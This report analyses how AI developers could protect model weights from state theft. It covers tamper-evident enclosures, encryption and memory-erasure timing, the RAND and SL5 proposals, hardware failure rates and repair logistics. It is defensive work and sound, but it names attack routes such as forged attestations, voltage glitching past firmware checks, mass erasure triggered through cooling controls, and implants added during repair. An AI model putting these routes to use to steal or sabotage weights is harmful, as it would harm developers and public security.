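Treaty inspectors also have more time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one of which secretly resumes. In the main example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up, so a monthly inspection could find the breach while the leader can still respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which cuts the catch-up time to less than six months after two years.

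Nuclear inspections likewise have the formal aim, according to the IAEA, of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in time, and of deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium, for example, as 8 kilograms. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes how inspectors choose their samples to detect the loss of one such quantity with a required probability. For model weights, the significant quantity is one copy, and an inspector could not detect the theft by checking for missing material because the original weights would still be there.

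Weight theft is closer to nuclear terrorism than to a state's weapons program. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* observes that a small diversion may matter little to a state with large facilities but a great deal to a terrorist group that wants only a few weapons. It argues that timely warning, a concept experts developed for states, doesn't apply directly to such groups.

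Seals have limits in treaty verification too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the least risky route. A state might leave every sealed tray alone and build a secret data center instead. Inspectors might also mistake a small violation for measurement error. This mistake is tolerable if small violations do little harm, but when the aim is to protect weights, a violation involving one tray can be the worst possible outcome.

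### Would the risk of exposure deter a state?

Detection could prevent a theft indirectly by deterring the thief. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open attackers, who don't care whether anyone finds out. Tamper evidence can deter only covert attackers.

Cankaya applies a rule from a paper on cryptography by Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

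*probability of detection* × *cost of being caught* > *expected gain*.

At the 4.5% monthly chance of detection for a single tray, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 22 times what the weights are worth to the thief to deter the theft. At the 99% chance for 100 trays, the loss would only have to be slightly more than the weights are worth to them.

A spy agency has good reasons to fear detection. If caught, it would lose its access to the company's later models. States reuse their tools, as RAND notes, so a discovered implant may also lead investigators to operations against other targets. The Soviets evidently took the risk of detection seriously, since they could switch off their typewriter bugs when inspectors came. Cankaya adds that the defender needs to detect a covert attacker only once.

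That last argument is much stronger for treaties than for theft. A state that secretly trains a model has to hide thousands of chips for months, but a thief needs secrecy only until the copy is complete. A thief discovered after that loses future access and faces some diplomatic trouble, but still has the weights.

In Gan's model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret program, because the other country responds by resuming its own development, which takes away most of the cheater's advantage. But no response takes away the advantage of having copied weights. Gan also stresses that deterrence is different from prevention. At the 32% threshold, a country that went ahead anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. All these figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration,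 so the gap between deterring and preventing is more informative than the exact percentages.

A state may also decide that a theft is worth the exposure. If its leaders believe that one model could give them a decisive military advantage, losing access to the next one won't seem important. Past penalties have often been mild. The four Russian officers caught outside the OPCW were simply put on a plane home. The top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop are probably the hardest to deter.

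Nuclear safeguards face the same problem with open defiance. In an account from the early 1980s, the IAEA described their main value as assurance that countries are keeping their promises. It called deterrence a "subsidiary purpose", which depended on the risk of early detection and on the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow. A country could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. None had done so by then, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspections could not prevent that, but other governments had time to react.

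Punishment also requires convincing evidence. Cankaya worries that a cheating state could blame an anomaly on faulty equipment, and that treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy an agreement. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps for investigating any other alarms. A company that finds a damaged seal on a server can investigate without anyone's agreement, but it would need much more evidence than the seal to persuade its government to impose sanctions on a foreign power.

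For these reasons, tamper evidence is probably better at discouraging routine espionage than a single operation to steal weights that a government considers decisive. In routine espionage, an intelligence service has many other targets and wants to protect its methods. An owner who fears the single operation needs a response that takes effect before the weights can be copied.

### What nobody has measured

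The IAEA's handbook says that deterrence is difficult to measure and warns against treating the absence of attacks as proof of it. An AI company that has never found an implant may have deterred every spy, attracted none, or missed the ones who came. Public cases don't show how well detection deters states, because operations that a state abandoned out of caution rarely become public.

There is also little agreement on what should happen after a detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't specify how to respond to a detected violation or what would make that response a deterrent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also leaves enforcement aside, and compares this with the nuclear system, in which the IAEA reports suspected violations and governments decide what to do. No comparable arrangement exists for stolen weights, so neither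 the company nor a foreign intelligence service can know what penalty a theft would bring.

The detection odds are easier to study, although the 90% in the example above is an assumption. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and several US institutions, simulates typical nuclear safeguards inspections to estimate the odds of detecting different amounts of missing material. An AI company could start with a simpler test, in which people trying to fool its inspectors hide harmless devices in randomly selected trays and the company counts how many the inspectors find.

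It could test the timing in the same way. The IAEA recommends repeated exercises in which a team plays the attackers, so that, for example, each shift of guards has its response time measured. In a data center, the team could try to copy a dummy file the same size as the real weights. No AI company appears to have published such results. Until one does, outsiders can calculate how fast a response needs to be, but they can't tell whether any particular site is fast enough.

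## Where could a protected boundary go around AI accelerators?

A running accelerator holds readable weights, so a protected boundary has to surround at least the processor and its memory. It could extend to a circuit board, a tray, a rack or a whole room. The operator has to encrypt data that crosses the boundary, and a lot of data crosses a small one. A larger boundary needs less encryption and less redesign, but a break-in exposes more.

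*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) contains the most detailed public comparison of possible boundaries. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would combine an enclosure with a small processor that checks whether an accelerator is following agreed rules. An enclosure meant to protect weights from theft would face many of the same problems.

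### Five sizes of boundary

The table uses figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, with 192 gigabytes of memory per GPU, four GPUs in a tray and 72 in a rack.

| Boundary | Where weights are readable | Links that need encryption | How heat gets out | Memory exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | One processor and its memory | Every link to other chips | Through a thin layer under the cooler | 192 GB |
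| Board with one accelerator | The same, but the boundary also covers the power circuits | Every link leaving the board | Through a thin layer, air openings or pipes | 192 GB |
| Tray | Four accelerators, and possibly the main processors | Links to other trays and to the network | Air openings or narrow pipes | 768 GB |
| Rack | 72 accelerators and the links between them | Links to other racks | Very large air openings or wider pipes | 13.8 TB |
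| Room | Potentially every machine and cable inside | Links leaving the room | The building's normal cooling | Everything in the room |

A one-terabyte model needs at least six of these GPUs, so a thief who breaks into one GPU, or even one tray, doesn't get the whole model. But two GPUs could hold a quarter of it, and RAND warns that a quarter might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities if the model consists partly of separate "experts", as many large models do.

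A thief who breaks into a GPU could also extract the key that proves its identity, then pose as that GPU and request the rest of the weights until the owner revokes the key. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed encryption scheme, each accelerator uses a single key for everything it sends, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. Someone who broke into one accelerator could therefore read and forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it. Occasional signatures with a separate private key would make forgery harder but would not stop eavesdropping.

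The chip package is probably the hardest boundary to attack. Tampering with the chip's microscopic circuits would likely take advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine that can cut and rewire them. A manufacturer could also add the protection early in the supply chain.

However, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures they take from the research institute Epoch AI. A sealed tray or rack needs less help from chipmakers, and one with standard dimensions could hold several types of accelerator.

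Unlike a board-sized boundary, a tray-sized one can also cover the main processors and their plug-in memory, where university teams attached cheap interposers in 2025.

### Encrypting the data that leaves

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for an NVIDIA H100. They assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations, and that the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 such operations per second. The share of its computing power that encryption would need is then

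*share* = 75 × *bytes per second* / (1.98 × 10^15).

| Data to encrypt | Speed | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Connection toward the wider network | 128 GB per second | 0.5% |
| NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs | 900 GB per second | 3% |
| All traffic between the processor and its memory | 3,000 GB per second | 11% |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might lower them. Delay need not be a serious problem either, because the chip can prepare the scrambling pattern before the data arrives, leaving only one very simple operation.

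The estimates suggest that a boundary around the whole package is better than one around the processor alone, which would leave the memory outside and require encrypting its traffic too. On NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs, memory bandwidth is about six times NVLink bandwidth, according to specifications published by VentureBeat.

Network switches complicate boundaries smaller than a rack. Some switches save time by combining results from several accelerators as the data passes through, but they can't do this while the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would need the same protection as the accelerators. An operator who seals every tray of GPUs would have to seal those switches as well, or give up the time they save.

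Every boundary also needs a gate for requests and answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the network card, because it sits on the path to the wider network and an operator can replace it without changing the GPU. Amazon already uses special network cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another.

A fast network card can handle 100 gigabytes per second, enough to send a terabyte in ten seconds, so the gate would have to limit outgoing data as well as encrypt it. The gate works better for a rack than for a tray, because in racks like NVIDIA's NVL72, GPUs in different trays communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the network card.

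### Getting the heat out

Each NVIDIA B200, a Blackwell GPU, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the boundary runs between the chip and its cooler, all of this heat has to pass through it. A layer of the epoxy from Götte and Scheuermann's example, 5 by 5 centimeters and a tenth of a millimeter thick, would make the chip 48°C hotter. If the boundary were a silicon die like AMD's, half a millimeter of silicon would add only about 2.4°C, not counting the joints between layers.

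A boundary farther out can enclose the cooler too, but the heat still has to leave. Four B200s in a tray give off 4.8 kilowatts. If air warms by 15°C as it passes through at 5 meters per second, the tray needs an inlet of about 530 square centimeters and an outlet about as big. Each opening would be larger than the front of a typical server 45 centimeters wide and 9 high.

Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam, which would leave no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors inside the enclosure could detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would also slow the air, so the openings might have to be larger still.

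Water carries much more heat than the same volume of air. If the water warms by 10°C, the tray needs about 7 liters a minute, which can flow through a pipe less than a centimeter across. The 72 GPUs in a rack give off about 86 kilowatts, not counting the main processors, switches and power supplies. Cooling them with air would take openings of roughly a square meter on each side of the rack, while cooling them with water would take pipes about 4 centimeters across.

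The newest racks pack chips so closely that they need liquid cooling, which makes them easier to enclose than air-cooled servers even though they produce more heat. Someone might still push a tool through a coolant pipe, so Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping one loop of liquid entirely inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop at the wall. This would block that route but add parts that can leak or clog inside an enclosure that operators want to open as rarely as possible.

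Power and data cables have to cross the boundary as well. IBM's 4758 card sends everything through one thin flat cable between the folds of its mesh. An NVL72 tray needs much heavier power connections, and its four GPUs can exchange more than 7 terabytes per second with the rest of the rack. Designers would have to build the tamper sensors around those connectors without degrading the signals.

### Clearing the weights from a running machine

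Suppose a sensor detects a hole in the enclosure while the accelerators are serving a model. A controller inside has to do three things, preferably all at once:

- Cut the data links, so that no more weights can leave or arrive.
- Erase the keys, so that a thief can't decrypt stored weights or recorded traffic.
- Make every accelerator overwrite its memory, where the weights are readable.

Overwriting the memory takes much longer than erasing a key. In the ideal case,

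*time* = *memory size* / *writing speed*.

A Blackwell GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory, writing at 8 terabytes per second, could overwrite all of its memory in 24 milliseconds. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes and a speed of about 22 terabytes per second, so it would need only 13 milliseconds. A full rack can take about as long as a single GPU. AMD's Helios rack has 31 terabytes of memory and a combined speed of 1.4 petabytes per second, according to VentureBeat, so it would take 22 milliseconds.

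A thief already copying at 128 gigabytes per second would get about 3 gigabytes in 24 milliseconds, or 0.3% of a one-terabyte model. RAND is unsure whether even 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief. An overwrite that takes the ideal 24 milliseconds is therefore fast enough, and one several times slower probably would be too. Ensuring that the overwrite happens at all is harder.

Overwriting needs power, which an attacker may cut first. At 1,200 watts per GPU, 24 milliseconds of overwriting takes about 29 joules, or 2,100 joules for all 72 GPUs in a rack. An AA battery stores several times that much energy but can't deliver the 86 kilowatts the rack would draw. Capacitors can release energy much faster than a battery, so designers could put a bank of them inside the boundary.

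Without backup power, nothing overwrites the weights. They fade from memory, but this can take seconds, or longer at low temperatures. To read them, an attacker would have to restore power and start the chip without clearing its memory. The chip should refuse to run the attacker's firmware, which lacks the manufacturer's signature, but Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can sometimes defeat this check by disturbing the supply voltage.

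Overwriting the weights may also fail because the accelerator controls access to its own memory, so a separate controller can only send it a command to overwrite them. If the accelerator has crashed or is running malicious firmware, it may not carry out the command, or may report that it has finished when it hasn't. The 4758's designers avoided this problem by erasing keys with a circuit that doesn't depend on the processor. A similar circuit could overwrite 192 gigabytes only if chipmakers built it into the memory or its controller.

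Encrypting the accelerator's memory would make it much easier to destroy access to the weights. An independent circuit could make them unreadable by erasing one small key, even if the power failed or the chip had crashed. The main objection is speed. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 11% suggests a substantial but tolerable slowdown, while *CloakLM* concluded that encryption would slow every calculation too much. Dedicated encryption circuits might overcome this objection, but neither estimate comes from a chip that has them.

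Weights are easier to encrypt safely than most data because they don't change during serving. Fast encryption becomes insecure if a chip uses the same scrambling pattern for two different pieces of data. A chip could avoid this for the weights by choosing a new key whenever it loads a model, but this wouldn't be enough for intermediate results, which the chip constantly rewrites.

In a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, a researcher reported tests of physically destroying GPUs in response to tampering. This approach would require permits, transport approval and protection for anyone handling the hardware.

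### Proposals for sealed devices

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gave developers two ways to store them at SL5. One is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave it each month, and several people would have to approve every transfer. At that rate, a terabyte would take 20 months to leave, or two months if the useful part is a tenth of that size.

The other is its proposed HSM-like device, which runs the model itself. RAND expected developers to train models on the isolated network and use these devices for serving, including at customers' own sites. The device's hardware would let it run and fine-tune the model but prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other measures, partly because no person or group could access the weights except through a few fixed operations.

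RAND is less clear about the required enclosure. It asks for "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has only four levels. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and that developers should consult national security agencies. In practice, this means an enclosure more secure than any with a public certificate.

The secure weight module, which ranked eighth in importance in the 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues, develops the same idea. It would have no operating system or drivers for an attacker to exploit. Its memory would have one area for weights, which the operator could write to only once, and another for inputs and outputs. Fixed pathways between the two areas would keep weights out of the second. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations.

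It might also be practical to prove mathematically that such a simple chip is secure, which is probably unrealistic for an ordinary GPU. But researchers don't yet know how to design an interface that gives useful answers without gradually revealing the model. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations an HSM can safely offer, and there is no comparable research for AI.

Gekker and colleagues report estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance that works against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. They think the complete module is probably several years away from production. They would like it to reduce performance by less than 10%, but nobody has a prototype to test this with. A terabyte model would need several chips, so either one module would have to contain many chips or the modules would need fast encrypted links between them.

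The SL5 draft of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, sets rules for accelerators without choosing a particular device. It requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, which is much broader than the protection in security chips that cover only the small part holding the keys. The draft leaves the choice of sensors and response to each organization's own threat assessment, and mentions zeroization only as a possibility.

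Its other, more specific rules for chips require accelerators to encrypt everything they send to one another and to keep their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot read. Before decrypting incoming weights, an accelerator must block the host's access to its memory, and it may restore access only after encrypting the data again. If chips followed this rule, an emergency response would have to clear the accelerators but not the host's memory.

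Current products don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for memory isolation and checking code, so an attacker who compromises that processor may undermine both. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that an accelerator can handle isolation itself. The draft sets a goal of making SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

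### Proposals for guarded buildings

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead describes purpose-built facilities that would run trained models at SL5. It concludes that developers can build them today with proven technology, although RAND had judged SL5 unachievable two years earlier.

The two conclusions are compatible because the new design gives up many of the features that make serving difficult. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. Its systems would be strictly separated and use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components meet their security requirements.

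Steve Comer of RAND and the security engineer William Young had presented similar choices five months earlier in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They chose a facility with no networking, few people on site and tight control over anything brought in. They accepted that it would be available only intermittently and that users would have to wait for answers. They also argued that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefits.

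These restrictions rule out a public chatbot with millions of customers, but an intelligence agency could still submit a batch of questions and collect the answers later. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit wider use. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so "can be built today" is a judgment about the technology and does not mean that a working facility exists.

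The SL5 draft also focuses on a model's use inside the company. Its main use case is a laboratory whose models do AI research, and it prohibits connections from the protected network to outside networks. Each protected area that holds weights must be in a single building, with no network link to other such areas. Of these SL5 proposals, only RAND's sealed device, which doesn't exist, is meant for serving the public.

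A guarded building can allow very slow leaks, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that tolerating them makes the defenses much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to leak. A key is small enough to leak quickly even at that rate, so the building would need much tighter shielding if a stolen key could unlock weights stored elsewhere.

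### Encryption that customers can already buy

These proposals remain on paper, but NVIDIA announced a commercial product in January 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that offers confidential computing across an entire rack. VentureBeat calls it the first to do so and reports that it encrypts every data connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

If the links between trays are encrypted, someone who taps a cable shouldn't learn the weights, so an enclosure can be smaller than a rack. The new racks' encryption could therefore provide about half of what a sealed tray needs.

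Confidential computing doesn't provide the physical enclosure. It includes no mesh around the tray and no circuit that clears memory when someone drills through the lid. The model still runs on unencrypted weights, as the AI security company Irregular explains, so someone who could read the memory directly would get them.

Customers still have to place some trust in their cloud provider, although VentureBeat suggests they can now verify security cryptographically instead. The TEE.fail attack used a stolen key to forge an attestation that passed verification, though it targeted earlier hardware. Attestation is also hard to use correctly. In a survey by the research firm IDC and an industry group, cited by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating it.

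### Sealed devices, guarded buildings or both?

Supporters of sealed devices worry most about insiders who can open the racks in a guarded building. If nobody can open the module, those insiders have much less to offer a state intelligence service. The module also responds to tampering far faster than guards can.

The case for guarded buildings is that they are available now. Governments have decades of experience with secure rooms, which work with any accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, although they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. A developer that waits several years for a secure weight module could have its weights stolen in the meantime.

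The most important consideration is probably who controls the building. A developer that runs models on its own site can choose the guards, limit visitors and build shielded rooms. If the hardware is in a customer's office or a foreign data center, the developer can't rely on these protections, and the device has to protect itself. Serving models to the public also favors sealed devices, because the isolation that makes RAND's facilities secure would cut off customers.

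The SL5 draft requires both, and Petrie and Aarne also favor layers. That seems right for a developer's own data centers, even if the layers share some weaknesses. A sealed tray looks like a reasonable size for the inner layer now that racks can encrypt the links between trays, provided operators can handle repairs and false alarms.

Guards also make a mediocre enclosure more useful. Suppose a state laboratory needs two days to open an enclosure without triggering it. That enclosure would poorly protect a server that thieves can take away, but it would work much better in a room where guards arrive within five minutes of an alarm. The attackers would then have to work in the room undetected for two days or get the guards' cooperation.

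## Can thousands of sealed racks be kept running?

Accelerators break often, and repairing one means opening its sealed enclosure. Each opening takes hardware out of service and gives an attacker a chance to alter it. Tamper sensors will also trip by mistake. These problems would cause little trouble with one or two racks, but a large cluster has more than a thousand.

A modern rack also has many parts that can fail. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, described in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 trays, plus nine trays of network switches. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, the rack would average 3.6 GPU failures a year, or about one every 101 days.

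### How often does the hardware fail?

The best-known measurements come from Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3. Over 54 days, a cluster of up to 16,384 H100 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Together, these faults work out to about 9% of GPUs a year, nearly double the assumed 5%.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them related to hardware. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 23%. GPU computation errors had once been the top cause but had fallen to 7%, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate faulty GPUs. Switches and cables caused 5%, and cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions. The cooling figure may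 not apply to liquid-cooled racks, which can leak.

Smaller clusters have had similar or higher failure rates. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200 GPUs in South Korea. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

The table shows these rates converted to a rack of 72 GPUs. The conversion assumes that each Meta server has eight GPUs, that IBM's percentages refer to servers, and that each IBM server is comparable to one of the rack's 18 trays.

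| Source of the rate | What it counts | Events per rack per year | One about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 5% of GPUs a year | 3.6 | 101 days |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Faulty GPUs and GPU memory | 6.5 | 56 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues | All hardware-related interruptions | 5.9 | 62 days |
| Lablup | All recorded failures | 16 | 23 days |
| IBM | Hardware failures | 4.3 to 10.8 | 34 to 85 days |

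Some interruptions can be fixed without opening the rack. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures were GPU errors with a code from the driver, and for all ten NVIDIA recommended restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Operators can do all of these remotely, as long as a reboot doesn't set off the tamper sensors. The most useful figure would be how often staff physically replace parts. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks this "hardware-swap rate" across its fleet and that the company's new AMD accelerators are approaching the reliability of its NVIDIA ones, but the paper gives no absolute rate.

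The rate for new racks could also be higher than Meta's. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper backplane connecting the GPUs in NVIDIA's racks was still unreliable after extensive testing. The backplane would be hard to reach inside a sealed rack. The calculations below use 5.9 openings a year, which is probably a high estimate if remote resets fix many faults.

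Cables between racks matter less because they can stay outside the boundary. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a monthly failure rate of 0.057% from Alibaba for the links between servers and switches. With one link per GPU, a rack would have one such failure about every two years.

Faults also tend to recur in the same machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators kept a server out of a job, though often because it was slow rather than because it had failed. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes how Meta identified 40 of these "lemons" and cut the failure rate of its large jobs from 14% to 4%. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. An operator could therefore run new trays with dummy weights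 for several weeks and reject the lemons before sealing the rest. The trays would need guarding during those weeks, because an implant added then would end up inside the seal.

### What do spares buy?

Spares let work continue while staff repair the broken hardware. The number needed depends on how long repairs take:

*average number out of service* = *failures per day* × *days per repair*.

A fleet of 1,400 racks has 100,800 GPUs. At 5.9 openings per rack per year, staff would open about 23 enclosures a day. If each opening stopped a whole rack for one day, about 23 racks would be out of service at any time, or 1.6% of the fleet. If each opening stopped a rack for four days, about 90 racks would be out of service, or 6.5%. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) assumes that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days and says this might be optimistic.

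If each tray were sealed separately, four-day repairs would leave about 90 trays out of service, less than 0.4% of the fleet, instead of 90 racks. This works only if the rest of the rack can keep running without the missing tray.

Another option is to put spare GPUs inside the sealed rack and leave the broken ones in place. Suppose a model uses 64 of the 72 GPUs and eight are spares. At a 5% annual failure rate, the spares would have about a 99% chance of lasting a year. At the Llama 3 rate, the chance would be about 79%. The operator would have to buy 12.5% more GPUs than the work requires, and a failed switch or pump could still force someone to open the rack.

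How much spares help depends on how the accelerators are connected. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that spares are easier to use in NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches. If one GPU dies, the other 71 can still reach each other. Google's TPUs are connected in a grid and pass data through their neighbors, so one failed chip causes routing problems.

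Even with central switches, one failure can idle many healthy GPUs during training. Arfeen and colleagues studied a common method that splits each layer of a model across a tightly connected group of 64 GPUs, so the whole group stops if one GPU fails. With just 0.1% of GPUs broken, training can lose nearly 10% of its throughput. Keeping a 32,000-GPU job at full size would take about 2,500 spares, or 7.6%.

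The proposed solution is to let a damaged group continue with, say, 62 GPUs. In simulations, this reduced the loss to 3%, or to less than 1% if the remaining GPUs could draw extra power. An enclosure would have to remove the extra heat.

Faster recovery also reduces the need for spares. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s and found that the job needed 5% extra GPUs if recovery took 2.2 hours, the average on the cluster it studied, but only 2% if recovery took five minutes. Inspecting and resealing a tray would add to the recovery time, unless staff could swap in a tray they had already inspected.

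### False alarms across a fleet

If each rack has one false trip per decade, 1,400 racks will have 140 a year, or one every 2.6 days. If each tray were sealed separately and had the same false-trip rate, there would be 2,520 trips a year, or about seven a day. The same number of accelerators would be interrupted, but staff would have 18 times as many enclosures to check.

One false alarm per rack per decade is a demanding target. *Technical Options* suggests using several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. But their false alarms add up, so to meet the target in a rack with ten sensors, each can trip by mistake only once a century. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent many false alarms, but an attacker who disabled all but one could then get in without triggering the response.

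Showing that false alarms are this rare also takes a lot of testing. After *T* years of testing without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per year, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per decade therefore takes about 30 rack-years without a false alarm. The anti-tamper radio's ten-day server test is compatible with a rate of more than 100 false alarms a year.

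The cost of a false alarm depends on the response. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise* puts the recent price of renting a B200 at about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, so a rack of 72 would rent for roughly $400 an hour. Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.1 million, or about $3.9 million with its share of networking and storage. The table uses assumed times of four hours to check and reload a rack and four days to replace one.

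| Response to a false trip | Time lost | Cost per trip | Cost of 140 trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound an alarm and keep running | None | Staff time | Staff time |
| Erase keys and weights, check the rack, reload | 4 hours | $1,600 | About $220,000 |
| Permanently disable the rack | 4 days | About $3.1 million | About $440 million |

Erasure costs little here because the rack survives. A trip during a training run costs more, since the other racks may have to wait. Salpekar and colleagues report that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute stop across 1,400 racks would cost about $93,000, and 140 such stops a year would cost $13 million, a small amount for a fleet whose computing time would rent for nearly $5 billion a year. Meta has a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, so the false trips would add only about 0.5% to the interruptions.

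Permanent disablement would destroy a tenth of the racks each year. *Technical Options* describes several ways to disable a chip permanently, such as releasing a burst of excess voltage from capacitors or igniting a reactive layer on the chip. These methods are meant to stop an operator from removing rules built into the hardware. An owner who only wants to protect weights doesn't need them, because erasing the weights and keys is enough.

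If a treaty did require permanent disablement, false trips would have to be extremely rare. Keeping losses below 1% of each rack's $3.9 million cost over a four-year life would require an average of no more than one false trip per rack in about 320 years. Demonstrating that rate would take nearly 1,000 racks running for a year without a false trip.

### Erasure as sabotage

A rival state that can reach the hardware might prefer to shut the model down during a crisis rather than steal it, and it could do so by triggering the tamper response.

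Someone standing next to a rack can trigger an erasure by drilling into it, but this adds little danger because the same person could smash the rack or cut its coolant pipes. Triggers that affect many racks at once are much more worrying. If the enclosures erase their secrets when they get too hot, as IBM's HSMs do, an attacker who takes over the building's cooling controls could trigger all of them. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft on AI data center security doesn't cover the systems that manage power and cooling. If each module needs regular permission from the owner to keep its keys, cutting the network would also make them all erase their keys. An attacker could also steal the credentials for a remote erase command.

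Reloading the weights may not take long. When Lablup restarted training jobs, its storage delivered about 150 gigabytes per second on average. At that speed, sending a terabyte to each of 1,400 racks would take about 2.6 hours, and a data center of that size would probably have faster storage.

Checking the racks would take far longer. If inspecting a rack takes as much work as a normal repair, a staff that can handle 23 openings a day would need about two months to check all 1,400. The owner would be under strong pressure to skip the inspections. An attacker who has added an implant to one tray could therefore trigger erasures everywhere and hope that the owner reloads the weights without inspecting the racks.

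Operators can limit the damage by copying the two-stage response of IBM's HSMs, so that rising heat first shuts down the accelerators and only extreme heat triggers erasure. A log of which sensor tripped, protected from alteration, would help staff decide which racks to inspect first. No network command should be able to disable hardware permanently, because someone with a stolen credential could then destroy $4.3 billion worth of racks.

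Adding controllers can also introduce risks. *Technical Options* considers putting several processors from different manufacturers in each accelerator to check one another, but warns that a single compromised processor might be able to sabotage the chip.

If an attack erased every HSM, the people holding the pieces of the backup key would have to combine them quickly, when it is hardest to tell a genuine request from a fake one.

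### Opening an enclosure for repair

An authorized opening has seven steps, and an attacker could exploit each of them.

| Step | What the operator does | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | Moves work to other machines | A forged fault report could get a healthy tray opened |
| Erase | Overwrites the weights and erases the keys | A crashed GPU may not respond |
| Repair | Replaces the broken part | The new part or the technician may bring in an implant |
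| Inspect | Compares the inside with a trusted reference | A hurried inspector may miss a small change |
| Reseal | Closes the enclosure and resets the sensors | The sensors may record an implant as normal |
| Attest | Checks the identity and software of each chip | A stolen key could produce a false attestation |
| Reload | Releases the key and sends the weights | Frequent approvals may become automatic |

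*Story of Two GPUs* describes a cluster where draining a server means waiting for its other jobs to finish. Staff then reboot the server, run a health check, and replace the GPU only if necessary. Draining and restarting could take up to 48 hours. A server that answers short requests can drain much faster, but the operator should still try a remote reset first, because an attacker gets another opportunity each time staff open the sealed hardware.

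Erasure is least reliable when the hardware is already broken. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug put some of Meta's solid-state drives into a read-only mode with critical errors. An operator can't overwrite a drive in that state, so the data must have been encrypted from the start, with the key stored where it can still be erased. For accelerator memory, staff should confirm that the power has been off long enough for its contents to fade before anyone opens the tray.

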